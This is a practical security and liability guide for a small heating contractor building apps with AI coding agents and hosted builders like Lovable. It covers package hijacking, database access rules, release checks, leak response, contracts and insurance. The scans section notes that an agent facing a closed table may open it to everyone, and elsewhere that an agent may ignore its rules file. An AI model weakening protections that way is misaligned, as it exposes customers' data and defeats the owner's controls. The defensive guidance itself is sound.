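Lovable first replied that it "did not suffer a data breach". It said it had originally intended "public" projects to show everyone both the code and the chat, as public projects on GitHub would, but conceded that many users had thought "public" meant only the finished app. By December 2025 Lovable had made projects private by default, but in February 2026 it accidentally reopened the chats of public projects. Its partners at HackerOne, which handles reports of security flaws, closed the reports because they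 thought the chats were supposed to be visible. In a second statement, which CommunityOne's *Lovable Clarifies Public Project Chat Visibility* reproduces, the company apologised for not properly addressing its mistake the first time. It also made the chats private again.

The two sides agree on most of the facts and differ mainly on whether the visible code was a fault or a setting that users misunderstood. The distinction matters little to someone who pasted a database password into a chat, because strangers could read it either way. Lovable also pointed to an independent security audit, so a vendor's audit certificate can't rule out a problem like this.

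The reports concern public projects, so the office manager should make hers private. She should enter keys only in the builder's storage for secrets and never paste them into a chat. Neither step would protect her if a flaw in the builder exposed private projects too, which is another reason to keep customers' names and addresses out of the invoice app.

### The contractor's own exposure

Most advice on supply-chain attacks is for software companies, which publish packages and run build systems (computers that reassemble a program after every change). The contractor does neither, so it has no publishing token that a worm could use to infect others through the firm.

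It also installs packages much less often. If the agent does so 20 times a year, at random times, the chance that one of those installs falls within a particular window of 2 hours and 32 minutes is about 0.6% (20 × 2.53 / 8,760). Even then, the install would do harm only if the app used the hijacked package. The total risk is higher, because there are many such attacks each year and some last for days. By comparison, a company that fetches the newest versions every hour would be hit by nearly every attack on a package it uses.

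The damage a malicious package can do depends on where the agent works. On the office manager's laptop, the package can reach the customer list and perhaps the passwords saved in her browser, unless the agent has its own restricted account. With a hosted builder such as Lovable or Replit, the package runs on the vendor's computers. It can steal the app's data and any keys stored there, but it can't reach files on the office laptop.

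A single flaw in a hosted builder can expose thousands of customers at once. The contractor can't repair it and may not hear about it for weeks. Platform flaws are therefore the main concern with a hosted builder, while hijacked packages are the main concern with an agent on the laptop. Malicious skills are a serious danger only if someone installs skills from strangers, and invented package names are probably the smallest risk of the four.

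A hosted builder is the better choice for the reduced invoice app, which holds only job numbers, hours and parts. An intruder would find little worth stealing, and the app's packages would have no access to the office files. The stock dashboard and the quote calculator can stay on the laptop, because an agent can probably build them with few packages or none.

### Low-effort defences

Nobody seems to have tested these defences in small firms. The table shows how each would probably have performed in the incidents above, based on how the attacks worked and how long they lasted.

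| Defence | PhantomRaven | Shai-Hulud and ChainDrop | LiteLLM | Malicious skills | Lovable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting three days before accepting a new version | Little help, as most packages went undetected for weeks | Avoids most bad versions | Avoids it | No help | No help |
| Fixing versions | No help with a new package | Protects an existing app | Protects an existing app | No help | No help |
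| Using few packages | Fewer chances to install one | Lowers the risk | Avoids it unless the app needs LiteLLM | No help | No help |
| Allowing only known plugins | No help | No help | No help | Avoids most | No help |
| Replacing secrets afterwards | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Makes exposed keys useless |

PyPI recommends setting the installer to ignore package versions less than, say, three days old, which gives researchers time to find malware. The Python installers pip and uv have such a setting, as do several JavaScript installers. The office manager can tell the agent, "Set this computer to refuse any package version less than three days old, and show me that it refuses one from today." The contractor's IT company could also do this in a few minutes. With a hosted builder, the vendor controls the installer, so she can only ask support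 how it handles new versions.

A delay of a few days works only against malware that someone discovers quickly. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes a campaign that had published eight malicious packages since August 2023. The delay also works partly because other people don't wait. PyPI received 13 reports about LiteLLM from worried users, and if every user had waited three days, the discovery might have come later. But researchers also scan new uploads, and a nine-person heating firm has no duty to be among the first to install them.

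The main drawback of waiting is that it also delays urgent fixes. If attackers are already exploiting a vulnerability in one of the app's packages, the app stays exposed for three more days. PyPI therefore advises pairing the delay with a tool that watches for security updates. Two common ones, Dependabot and Renovate, skip the delay for these updates by default. If the contractor has neither and the IT company or the hosting company warns of an urgent fix, the office manager can have the agent install only that version immediately.

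**Locking package versions.** A lock file records the exact version of every package in an app, including those installed only because another package needs them, along with a checksum that reveals whether a file has changed. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installs fetched the newest version automatically, which is why the attack spread so fast. People who used LiteLLM's official ready-to-run copy were safe because its package versions were locked. The office manager can ask the agent to keep a lock file with checksums and to update packages only when she says so. She should repeat this when she reports an error, because the agent may try to fix it by updating everything. A lock file doesn't protect the first installation, and it keeps flawed versions in place until someone updates them.

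**Using few packages.** The office manager can ask the agent to list the packages it chose, with a reason for each, and to remove any the app can do without. Using fewer packages may also mean fewer invented names, since Spracklen and colleagues found that models suggesting a smaller range of packages also made up fewer. Choosing only popular packages doesn't protect against hijacking, because attackers prefer widely used packages, such as Keyv.

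**Allowing only known plugins.** The simplest rule is to install no skills. The office manager loses little by this, since the security add-on that Deng and colleagues tested did no better than asking for production-ready code. If she needs a connection to QuickBooks, she should add it from the agent's own settings and check that it comes from the maker of the agent or the accounting software. A familiar name doesn't guarantee safety, as the infected Zapier packages show.

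Stolen keys keep working until someone cancels them, and many victims are slow to do so. The second wave of the Shai-Hulud npm malware exposed about 400,000 secrets. Over 60% of the stolen npm tokens still worked in early December, at least a week after the attack, according to Xcitium's *Shai-Hulud NPM Malware Attack Exposes 400,000 Secrets and Underscores Supply Chain Risks* (2025), which cites the security company Wiz.

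The contractor first has to find out whether it was affected by an attack. When the office manager hears of one, she can ask the agent whether any of the firm's programs use the compromised package and, if so, which version. LiteLLM published a list of safe versions, and FutureSearch offered a tool for checking in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026).

If the laptop may be infected, she should disconnect it from the internet before she cancels anything. Falcon Internet (2026) describes a worm called Miasma that plants a decoy token and deletes the user's files if someone cancels the token while the computer is online. She should then change the passwords from a clean device, starting with the office email and the bank, and have the IT company wipe the laptop and reinstall its software.

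New passwords don't protect data that a thief has already copied. If the customer list was on the laptop, the contractor would also have to call every household with a key safe and ask them to change the code.

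## Putting the app online and keeping it maintained

The fitters can't use the invoice app from their vans until it has a web address, but strangers can then use that address to send the app requests that can't be made by clicking its buttons.

### Why an unlisted link doesn't protect an app

Strangers may be able to find the app through a search engine, even if the office manager thinks it is private because she has given the link to only seven people. Lovable, Replit, Base44 and Netlify all let customers publish apps under the vendor's own domain. WIRED's *Thousands of Vibe-Coded Apps Expose Corporate and Personal Data* reports that RedAccess, an Israeli security company, found thousands of apps by searching Google and Bing for those domains. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that some of the tools made apps public unless the user changed a setting.

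RedAccess told Axios that about 5,000 of the 380,000 public items it found contained sensitive company data. WIRED reports a lower figure, saying that close to 2,000 of 5,000 apps seemed to reveal private data. Outsiders can rarely tell real records from invented ones, but RedAccess says the owners of a few dozen apps confirmed a leak, according to PPC Land's *vibe coded apps are exposing corporate and personal data*.

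Strangers can also find an app that no search engine lists. Symbiotic Security found 58% of the apps in *We Scanned 1,072 Vibe Coded Apps, 98% Had Security Flaws!* (2026) through search engines, 23% in a public archive of web pages, 14% by guessing names, and 5% in public logs of security certificates. A new web address usually needs such a certificate, and the issuer normally records the address in a public log, so a stranger could learn it before the firm has shared it with anyone.

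### The Lovable database flaw

In a traditional web app, the visitor's browser contacts a program on a server, and that program queries the database. In many Lovable apps, the browser queries the database directly. Supabase often hosts the database, and each request carries a key that the app gives to every visitor. Supabase's *Aikido* confirms that this key is expected to be visible to visitors. Because the key identifies the app rather than the visitor, the database decides who may read what through row-level security, a rule it applies to each row of a table.

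Suppose the contractor had built its customer portal after all, with three households in the table:

| Household | Key-safe code | Account that may read the row |
|---|---|---|
| Adams | 4471 | adams |
| Brown | 0926 | brown |
| Clark | 7305 | clark |

When Adams logs in, the page requests Adams's row. Anyone with a little technical knowledge can copy that request from the browser, remove the name and ask for every row. The rule in the database then determines how many rows come back.

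| Rule in the database | Rows Adams can get | Rows a stranger can get |
|---|---|---|
| The account must match the row | 1 | 0 |
| Anyone who has logged in may read | 3 | 0 |
| No rule, or a rule that allows everything | 3 | 3 |

The portal looks the same in all three cases because the page only requests Adams's row. With the real customer list, a missing rule would give a stranger about 900 addresses and their key-safe codes. The second rule is no better than a missing one if strangers can create their own accounts. Symbiotic Security found open sign-up in 220 of the 1,072 apps it examined.

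Even a correct rule can only allow or block access to a whole row. If Adams's row includes a private note such as "always pays late", Adams can read that too. *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), Matt Palmer's technical description of the flaw, therefore recommends keeping sensitive details in a separate table with its own rule.

In *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*, Palmer (2025), who worked at Lovable's competitor Replit, describes finding the flaw in March 2025 on Linkable, a Lovable-built site that turned LinkedIn profiles into websites. One altered request returned the email addresses of about 500 people. By May, Linkable had a rule for logged-in visitors, but Palmer could bypass it by removing the login details from the request. Palmer also added a record marked "paid" without paying.

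Lovable introduced a security scan in April 2025, but the scan would have passed a rule that allows everything. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025) lists the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail*, Lovable disputes the entry, arguing that customers accept responsibility for protecting their apps' data. That may be right as a matter of contract, but an office manager who has never heard of these rules can hardly fix a missing one.

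### Counting rows with two accounts

The earlier test, in which the office manager pastes one fitter's web address into another fitter's browser, checks only the app's pages. To check the database itself, she can count rows in a test copy that has the same rules as the live app:

1. She creates accounts for two invented people, Adams and Brown, and enters one record for each of them and one for Clark.
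2. She asks an agent: "Query the database directly, without using the app's pages. Request every row of every table as Adams, then as Brown, then without logging in. Show me what comes back."
3. She compares the results with what she expects, which is one record for Adams, one for Brown and none for the stranger.
4. She has the agent repeat the request with a manager's account, which should return all three records. If it returns none, the test isn't working.
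5. She has the agent try to change Brown's record as Adams, and then opens the record herself to see whether it changed.

For the invoice app, she would use two fitters and their timesheets. She only needs to recognise three names, so she doesn't have to read code. Because she relies on the agent to run the test properly, she should use a different agent from the one that built the app. Palmer points out that some hosting companies also let an owner view the data as a particular user, which gives her a second way to check. Nobody seems to have measured how many faulty rules a test like this catches.

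### Scans of live apps

Palmer's scan covered only homepages, and later researchers checked far more apps. Escape's *Methodology* describes a scan of apps from Lovable, Base44 and similar builders. Loupia's *Plus de 16 000 bases de données Supabase exposent des données personnelles* (2026) reports on a study by the security company UpGuard, and Abbi Labs' *security monitoring for AI-built apps* gives its method. Cornelißen's *Lovable-Apps* (2026) summarises a study by the Hamburg security firm Crissy Field.

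| Scan | Sample | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palmer, March 2025 | 1,645 projects in Lovable's showcase | Altered the homepage's requests to ask for all rows | 170 projects (10.3%) had inadequate rules |
| Escape, 2025 | Over 5,600 public apps | Searched the code sent to browsers and tested the apps passively | Over 2,000 vulnerabilities, over 400 secrets, 175 cases of exposed personal data |
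| Symbiotic Security, June 2026 | 1,072 apps that use Supabase | Queried databases with the public key | 39 apps had tables that anyone could read |
| UpGuard, September 2026 | About 300,000 websites that use Supabase | Asked each for a table called "users" | 16,326 readable databases, 9,104 of them with personal data |
| Crissy Field, November 2026 | 34,545 Lovable projects that use Supabase | Recorded what each site sent to a visitor who had not logged in | 7,403 sites sent email addresses |

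None of these researchers is neutral. Palmer worked for a competitor, and the other four scans come from companies that sell security products or audits.

The 98% in Symbiotic Security's title is misleading. It refers to the 1,046 apps with at least one finding, and the same number lacked a browser setting whose absence the company rates as low severity. The company also counts a visible public key as a high-severity flaw, although Supabase intends the key to be visible. The 39 apps with readable tables are more informative. They make up 3.6% of the sample, but the scanner needs the public key to query a database and found a key in only 308 apps, so the rate among apps it could test was probably closer to 13%.

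Symbiotic Security also reports 172 apps in which anyone could delete records, but says its scanner modified no data. Some of these may be false alarms, because a database can accept a delete request but delete nothing if its rules hide every row.

UpGuard's result amounts to roughly 5% of the websites. It misses any exposed table not named "users", and it includes apps that people wrote. AI agents now create 60% of Supabase's new databases (Knight, 2026, *Supabase rebuilds its backend for agent-native governance*), so the sample probably contains many apps built by agents and many written by people.

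The 7,403 sites Crissy Field found are 21% of the Lovable projects it examined. The firm doesn't present this as a leak rate, because some of the addresses were public contact details or test data, and its sample doesn't represent all Lovable apps. But some of the leaks were clearly real. Cornelißen mentions more than 1,000 records with passport numbers and 280,000 emails that one company had sent to its customers.

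These rates are far below the 91.0% of live apps in which Deng and colleagues found a vulnerability, mainly because most of the scans looked for one kind of flaw from outside. The flaw is still common enough that the office manager should test for it.

Since 30 October 2026, Supabase has blocked browser access to new tables by default, but older tables keep their existing access, according to Abbi Labs. The row count is therefore most important for apps built before that date. Newer apps still need it, because an agent that gets an error from a closed table may open the table to everyone.

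### A release checklist

The office manager should complete these steps in order before the fitters enter any real hours:

1. Let an established provider handle sign-in. If the fitters log in with their Google or Microsoft accounts, the app doesn't have to store passwords. When the security company Invicti examined a few dozen AI-generated apps by hand, it kept finding the same built-in secrets and common login details, as Invicti's *security issues in vibe coded web apps analyzed* reports. She should also switch off self-registration and check by trying to sign up with a private email address.

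2. Limit access to staff. Many hosting services can put a company login in front of the whole app. She can check this by opening the address in a private window on a phone with the Wi-Fi off. She should see a login page and nothing else.

3. Keep secrets out of the browser, because a visitor can read everything the browser receives. The public key may be there, but Supabase also issues a service key that ignores the row rules, and this must stay on the server. *Keys on Doormats* (2026) reports a search of 10 million popular websites that found 1,748 working keys, which had been exposed for 12 months on average. A secret scanner should therefore check the published site as well as the project folder.

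4. Leave payments to a payment company. The app can link to that company's own payment page, so that it never handles card numbers. It should mark an invoice as paid only when the payment company confirms the payment, since Palmer was able to write "paid" into Linkable's database.

5. Switch on logs and keep them private. They should record who logged in and which records they opened or changed. She can enter a wrong password and then look for the failed attempt in the log. *Your Space is My Zone* (2026) identifies 936 AI apps that followed the official advice on storing secrets but may have leaked them through logs that anyone could read.

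6. Name an owner and a deputy. The office manager already owns the app, so the firm's owner can be her deputy. One of them must be able to take the app offline on a day when the other is away.

No study seems to have tested whether firms that follow such a list have fewer leaks. Limiting access to staff is probably the most useful step for a firm without a reviewer, because it works even if the app's pages are full of flaws. But it doesn't necessarily protect a database that the browser contacts directly. A former fitter who saved the database's address and public key could still query it from home, so the rules on which rows each user can access have to be right too.

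### The months after release

An app can become unsafe even if nobody changes it, because researchers keep finding flaws in the software it runs on. In September 2026, Supabase released a database update that fixed 44 vulnerabilities. New projects received it automatically, but owners of existing projects had to start the upgrade themselves, according to Firerun's *Supabase Patches 44 Postgres CVEs, Some Fixes Need Your Action* (2026). Four of the fixes could require further work. One concerned indexes, which databases use to find records quickly. Some databases could return incomplete results until someone rebuilt their damaged indexes. In an invoice app, a timesheet might appear to be missing.

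The office manager can paste such a notice into the agent and ask which parts apply to her app. She should install the update on the test copy and repeat the control totals and the row count before updating the live app. If a hosted builder manages the database, she should ask its support team who installs these updates.

The app can stop working when the registration of its web address runs out, the card that pays for hosting expires, or a key reaches its end date. She can add reminders to the firm's calendar a month before each date and have them sent to a shared mailbox. The web address matters most because, if it lapses, a criminal could register it and show the fitters a copy of their login page.

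**Later changes by the agent.** An agent can undo a protection while working on something unrelated. Linkable's data had moved to a different table by May 2025, and the rule on the new table didn't cover visitors without a login. New features often need new tables, and each table needs its own rule. The office manager should repeat the row count after every change, even one that seems unrelated to security. She can also list the protections, such as "each fitter sees only his own hours", in a file the agent reads at the start of each session. The agent may ignore the file, so she still needs the row count.

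**When the office manager leaves.** The office manager may be the only person who knows how the app works. The accounts for hosting, the database and the web address should belong to the firm, with the owner as a second administrator. A one-page sheet should list these accounts, the app's protections, where the backups are and how to take the app offline. Once a year, the owner should try to take the test copy offline and bring it back using only the sheet, while she watches without helping. If he gets stuck, they can correct the sheet while she is still there. When she leaves, he should close her accounts that day and replace any key she could have copied.

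### A one-page plan for a suspected leak

The first sign of a leak may be an email from a stranger. Symbiotic Security has an AI model draft warnings to the owners of vulnerable apps, so a genuine warning can look like spam. The office manager shouldn't click any links or pay the sender, but she should run the row count that day. Many owners are slow to react. In *Keys on Doormats*, only about half of the exposed keys were gone two weeks after the websites were notified.

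If the test shows a leak, or she can't rule one out, she and the owner can follow this plan:

1. Write down the time, what someone saw and who reported it, and take screenshots.
2. Switch off outside access to the database, then take the app offline. Removing the pages alone leaves the database open to anyone who has its address and public key.
3. Save the logs and a copy of the database before anyone repairs anything. The hosting company may delete old logs, and an agent's repair could overwrite evidence.
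4. Replace every secret the app uses, starting with the database's service key.
5. Call the IT company and the insurer, and find out whether the law requires the firm to report the leak, because the deadline can be short.
6. List everything a stranger could have read. If the logs don't show who read what, assume that someone copied all of it.
7. Phone anyone in immediate danger that day, such as households whose key-safe codes were exposed.
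8. Put the app back online only after someone outside the firm has checked the repair.

The fitters can write their hours on paper in the meantime. The owner should print the plan, including the phone numbers, because he may not be able to get into the firm's email when he needs them.

### When to retire the app

An abandoned app that is still online is especially dangerous, because it keeps its data but nobody installs updates or notices a break-in. The contractor should retire the invoice app if any of these happens:

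- Nobody agrees to take over as its owner.
- The same access fault comes back after a repair.
- The agent can't install a security update without breaking the app.
- The fitters have mostly gone back to paper.
- A subscription would cost less than the hosting, the reviews and the office manager's time.

Before closing the app, she should export the records the accountant needs and check that the file opens on another computer. She can then delete the database and its old copies, cancel the keys and end the subscriptions. The firm should keep paying for the web address for another year or two because fitters may still have the link saved on their phones.

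## Who bears the loss

When a home-made app leaks data or loses money, the people harmed normally claim against the firm that uses it. The firm can then try to recover the money from the company behind the coding agent, its bank or its insurer. It can't count on any of them, because the agent's maker has capped its liability, the bank may only have followed instructions, and the insurance policy may exclude the loss.

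How much of the loss the contractor bears depends on what went wrong and where the firm is. For example, a stranger might copy the customer list, the firm might pay a supplier twice or pay a fraudster, or the owner might sell the invoice app to another heating firm, where it causes damage.

### What the makers of coding tools promise

The table compares Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* with Lovable's *Terms of Service* (2026), which took effect in August. An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's legal claims.

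| | Anthropic | Lovable |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the code | "As is", with no promise that it is accurate or free of errors | "As is", with no promise that it is accurate or reliable |
| Who has to check it | The customer, "including where human review is appropriate" | The user, who is "solely responsible" |
| Most the company will pay | The customer's fees for the previous 12 months | The user's payments over the previous 12 months |
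| Indemnity for the customer | Only for claims about intellectual property, such as copyright | None |
| Indemnity the customer gives | For claims about its inputs or forbidden uses | For claims about its data, misuse or lawbreaking |
| Governing law | Irish for the UK, the European Economic Area and Switzerland, otherwise Californian | Delaware |

If the contractor pays $50 a month, the most it could normally recover is $600. If a leak costs the firm $40,000, at least $39,400 would have to come from elsewhere. Both companies also exclude liability for lost profits. The limits apply only as far as the law allows, but businesses generally have less protection against harsh contract terms than consumers do.

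Anthropic's indemnity would help if a software company claimed that the invoice app copied its code, but not if a household's address leaked through a missing access check. It also excludes copyright claims that arise from combining the agent's code with other companies' technology, which could include the packages an app relies on. Mondaq's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers* adds that AI companies generally don't extend such indemnities to users of free versions.

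The office manager may not have a business contract. Anthropic's consumer terms cover its Free, Pro and Max plans, including any use of Claude Code through them. The owner should therefore buy a business plan in the firm's name.

Lovable's terms are a particular problem for a firm without a reviewer because they forbid using AI output "without appropriate review" for sensitive purposes, including financial ones. Payroll is a financial use, and invoicing probably is too. Lovable's standard plans also exclude bank account numbers, card data and government identifiers, so a payroll app with the fitters' bank details would break the terms. If someone then sued Lovable over that data, the contractor would have to cover the claim.

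Other toolmakers also leave the checking to the customer. The *Enterprise Terms of Service* of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, have almost the same clause about human review as Anthropic's. Lovable certifies experts whom customers can hire but guarantees nothing about their work, so a dissatisfied client can claim only from the expert. The owner should ask any hired reviewer for proof of professional liability insurance.

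### A leaked customer list in the UK and the EU

Suppose the contractor had put all 900 households in the app, and a stranger copied the list with the key-safe codes. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the UK's version of it, the contractor is the controller, the party that decides why and how to use the data. The hosting company is usually a processor, which handles data on the controller's behalf. Households can claim compensation from the contractor, and from the host too if it broke its own duties. A contractor that has paid the whole sum can ask the host to repay its share, though the host will cite the liability cap in its terms.

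Article 32 of the GDPR requires security that suits the risk, taking into account the cost and the available technology. Small firms are not exempt. In a 2023 case about a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that a successful attack doesn't by itself prove the security was inadequate. But the controller has to prove its security was adequate, which is hard for a firm where nobody has read the code. The contractor's best evidence would be dated records of its row counts, AI reviews and repairs, and a report from a paid reviewer.

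The court also held that the fear of misuse can count as damage. In 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested that about €100 might be appropriate for a Facebook user who had only lost control of some personal data. At that rate, 900 households would be owed €90,000, even if no burglar ever used a code. British courts don't have to follow either ruling.

The contractor has 72 hours from learning of the leak to report it to the data protection authority, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It must also tell the households without undue delay if the risk to them is high, as it would be with key-safe codes. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports only for high-risk leaks. A firm should plan for the 72-hour deadline until such a change takes effect.

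The maximum fine for inadequate security in the EU is €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In the UK it is £8.7 million or 2%, on the same basis. Small firms pay far less. In April 2025 the UK's Information Commissioner fined the law firm DPP Law £60,000 after hackers got in through an administrator's account that lacked a second login step. The firm took 43 days to report the attack.

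### A leaked customer list in the US

The US has no general federal data protection law like the GDPR. Every state requires businesses to notify people about data breaches, but most of these laws cover only a name combined with certain details, such as a Social Security number, a driver's license number, or a bank account number with its access code. A business that leaked a payroll file with the fitters' Social Security numbers would therefore have to notify them, but in many states it might not have to notify anyone about a leak of addresses and key-safe codes. Deadlines vary, and California and New York allow 30 days.

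The owner should phone the households whichever US state he is in. A burgled household could sue the firm for negligence, and would have a stronger case if the owner had known about the leak and not told the household. Households that have suffered no concrete harm, such as a burglary, would find it harder to sue than they would in the EU. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also act against firms of any size for unfair or deceptive security practices.

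The FTC's Safeguards Rule has stricter requirements for businesses it treats as financial institutions, including tax preparers and mortgage brokers. A contractor that only sends invoices is probably not one of them, but the accountant who does its year-end books may be. A firm with records on fewer than 5,000 consumers doesn't need a written risk assessment, annual penetration tests, a written incident plan or an annual report to its board. It still needs encryption, a second login step, and secure development practices for any in-house app that handles customer information. It also has to tell the FTC within 30 days if the unencrypted data of 500 or more consumers leaks. A small tax preparer that has an AI agent build a client database and never has the code checked would therefore struggle to comply, despite the exemption.

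### A supplier paid twice, or a fraudster paid once

If a program pays a pump supplier $480 twice, the supplier in the US, the UK and the EU generally has to return the second payment, because it received the money by mistake. The contractor loses little unless the supplier goes bankrupt before returning it. The bank rarely owes anything, since it did as instructed. Under American law, though, it may bear the loss if it had agreed with the contractor on a procedure for catching duplicate payments and failed to follow it.

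A payment to a fraudster is much harder to recover. The contractor normally still owes the real supplier, because paying someone else doesn't settle the debt. American courts may shift the loss to the supplier if its carelessness helped the fraudster. In *Beau Townsend Ford v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018), a hacker used the seller's email account to redirect the payment for 20 cars. A federal appeals court sent the case back for trial on which dealer had been better able to prevent the loss.

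Whether the bank has to repay the contractor depends on the country and on who gave the instruction.

| | US business | UK firm with fewer than ten people | EU business |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner approves a payment to a fraudster's account | The firm usually bears the loss | The bank usually repays it, up to £85,000 per claim | The firm usually bears the loss, unless the bank failed to check the payee's name |
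| A thief pays himself with a stolen login | The firm often bears the loss | The bank repays all but £35, unless the firm was grossly negligent | The bank repays it, unless its contract with the firm lawfully excludes this |

In the US, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, as adopted by the states, governs most business transfers. Suppose the agent saves the contractor's bank login in a file, and a thief finds it and sends himself $30,000. The bank bears the loss at first because the payment was unauthorised. But the loss shifts to the contractor if the two had agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure, such as a password and a code sent by text, and the bank followed it in good faith. The contractor can then shift the loss back only by proving that the thief did not get in through its staff or a source it controlled, which it can't do here because the password was on its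 own computer.

An American consumer who reports a stolen bank login within two business days normally loses no more than $50. The federal law that sets this limit covers only accounts held mainly for personal purposes, so it doesn't protect a sole trader who pays suppliers from a business account.

Article 4A also lets a bank rely on the account number alone if it doesn't know that the name and number belong to different people. A fraudster can therefore divert a payment by changing only the account number on a supplier's bill. The ACH network carries most American direct deposits and many supplier payments. Since June 2026, its rules have required even small businesses that send payments through it to have procedures for spotting fraud.

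A small British firm is much better protected. The UK treats a business as a micro-enterprise if it has fewer than ten people and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €2 million. Such a firm has largely the same rights against its bank as a consumer has, including the right to reimbursement for domestic transfers that a fraudster tricked it into making. The nine-person contractor could qualify, but might lose these rights if it hired a tenth person.

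In the EU, banks can contract out of much of this protection for business customers, although each country may choose to treat micro-enterprises as consumers. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check whether the payee's name matches the account number. The owner should never ignore a mismatch.

All these rules assume that a person gives the instruction or a thief steals a login. If the contractor gives an agent its bank login and the agent pays a false invoice, the bank can argue that the firm authorised the payment. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan makes customers bear the losses their AI agents cause. It is also unclear whether the British reimbursement rules apply when a fraudster deceives only a program. An owner who releases every payment himself avoids both problems.

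### Card numbers, taxes and wages

Businesses that accept cards agree in their contracts to follow a security standard called PCI DSS. If the invoice app handled card numbers, the standard would require a review of the app's custom code before release. A manual reviewer would need to know secure coding and could not be the person who wrote the code, and the contractor has no one who qualifies. If the app only links to a payment company's page, the contractor can usually fill in the shortest self-assessment form. After a theft of card data, the firm's bank may pass on to the firm the cost of the investigation and any penalties from the card networks.

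Tax authorities hold the employer responsible, whichever program calculated the tax. In the US, the penalty for late payroll tax deposits ranges from 2% to 15% of the amount. An owner who deliberately spends tax withheld from employees' wages on something else can become personally liable for the full amount. In the UK, the penalty for a careless error is up to 30% of the extra tax, but a firm that took reasonable care pays no penalty. The contractor could show reasonable care with its known-answer tests, month of parallel running and accountant's approval. EU countries set their own penalties.

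A payroll error can also cost a firm more than the unpaid wages. Suppose the payroll program fails to pay seven American fitters for one hour of overtime each per week, at $45 an hour, for 50 weeks before anyone notices. The firm owes them $15,750. If federal overtime law covers those hours, the firm may owe the same amount again in damages, for a total of $31,500, unless it can show that it acted in good faith and had reasonable grounds to think it was complying. British fitters could claim the missing wages at a tribunal.

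Some payroll services promise to pay tax penalties caused by their own mistakes. Neither Anthropic nor Lovable makes a similar promise for software its agent writes, so part of what a firm pays for a payroll subscription buys a guarantee that a home-made program lacks.

### Selling the app to another firm

Suppose the contractor sells the invoice app to a second heating firm, and the app undercharges by $300 on each of 60 jobs, a loss of $18,000. The buyer's claim against the contractor depends mainly on the sales contract, because courts in the US and the UK rarely let a business recover purely financial losses through negligence or product liability. The contract can limit what the contractor owes, but in the UK a limit in standard terms has to be reasonable, and other European countries have their own rules on such limits. If the contractor had to pay the $18,000, the toolmaker's liability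 cap would again leave it with almost all of the loss.

If the contractor also hosts the app, it probably becomes a processor of the buyer's customer data under the GDPR. It would then have its own security duties, and the buyer's customers could claim compensation from it directly.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive adds claims that no sales contract can exclude. European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* states that the directive covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. Member states have until that date to write it into national law. The Council of the European Union's text counts software as a product, and Pliauskaite (2024), in *EU Product Liability Directive Reform*, also lists software as a service and AI systems. According to DataGuidance's *EU*, the developer of a program counts as its manufacturer. The contractor therefore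 takes on a manufacturer's liability by selling the app under its own name, even though an agent wrote all the code.

To establish this liability, an injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. If the case is too technical for the injured person to prove, a court can presume the defect or the causal link.

Only people can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage:

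- injury or death, including psychological harm that a doctor recognises
- damage to property, unless the owner used it exclusively for work
- destruction or corruption of data that the person did not use for work

The directive therefore does not cover the buyer's lost $18,000 or its corrupted ledger, nor does it cover a leak of customers' addresses unless someone suffers medically recognised harm. But if the owner adds a feature that calculates a boiler's pressure setting, and a wrong figure causes a leak that floods a living room, the household could claim for its carpet and anyone hurt could claim for the injury. An in-house app is not entirely exempt, because the directive also counts a business that develops a product for its own use as a manufacturer. A heating contractor in the EU should therefore keep safety calculations out of home-made software, whether or not it sells the software.

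The directive's provision for small software makers gives them only limited protection. Suppose a boiler manufacturer builds the contractor's program into its own product, the program fails, and the manufacturer compensates a household. The manufacturer could normally recover the money from the contractor. A contractor that is a small or micro-enterprise can negotiate for the manufacturer to waive that right in advance, but the household could still claim from the contractor directly.

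The UK still uses its older law, the Consumer Protection Act 1987. It is unclear whether the Act covers software that people download or use online, and the Law Commission is reviewing the Act. In the US, product liability law differs by state, and courts disagree about when software counts as a product.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products that contain software. Makers have had to report attacks on their products since 11 September 2026, and most of the other requirements apply from 11 December 2027.

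The act covers products that a business supplies to others on the EU market, whether paid or free. It doesn't cover tools that the contractor builds and only the contractor uses, such as the stock dashboard, the quote calculator and its own invoice app. Software that runs entirely on the seller's website is also mostly outside the act. But if the contractor sold the invoice app for customers to install on their phones or computers, the contractor would probably be a manufacturer under the act.

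A contractor that sold the app would, as its manufacturer, have to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that someone was exploiting a flaw in it, and send a fuller report within 72 hours. Small and micro-enterprises aren't fined for missing the 24-hour deadline, but they still have to report. From December 2027 a seller will also have to assess the app's security risks, list its components, release it without known exploitable flaws, and normally provide security updates for at least five years. A firm where nobody can read the code could hardly do this without hiring someone, so the contractor shouldn't sell the app.

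### What insurance covers

Cyber insurance typically pays for investigators, lawyers, notices to customers and some compensation claims. It is probably the contractor's best protection against a large leak, because the policy limit can be hundreds of times higher than a toolmaker's cap on liability. But coverage depends on what the firm told the insurer.

Application forms for cyber insurance commonly include questions about backups, updates and second login steps. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel the cyber policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer. Travelers argued that the company had claimed to protect its servers with a second login step when it protected only its firewall. They agreed to void the policy. The office manager should therefore check each answer with the IT company before the owner signs the form.

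In the UK, an insurer can reduce its payment if a firm carelessly leaves something out when applying for cover. For example, if the insurer charged £1,000 but would have charged £2,000 had it known about the firm's home-made app, it can pay half the claim. The owner should tell the insurer about the app even if the form has no question about it.

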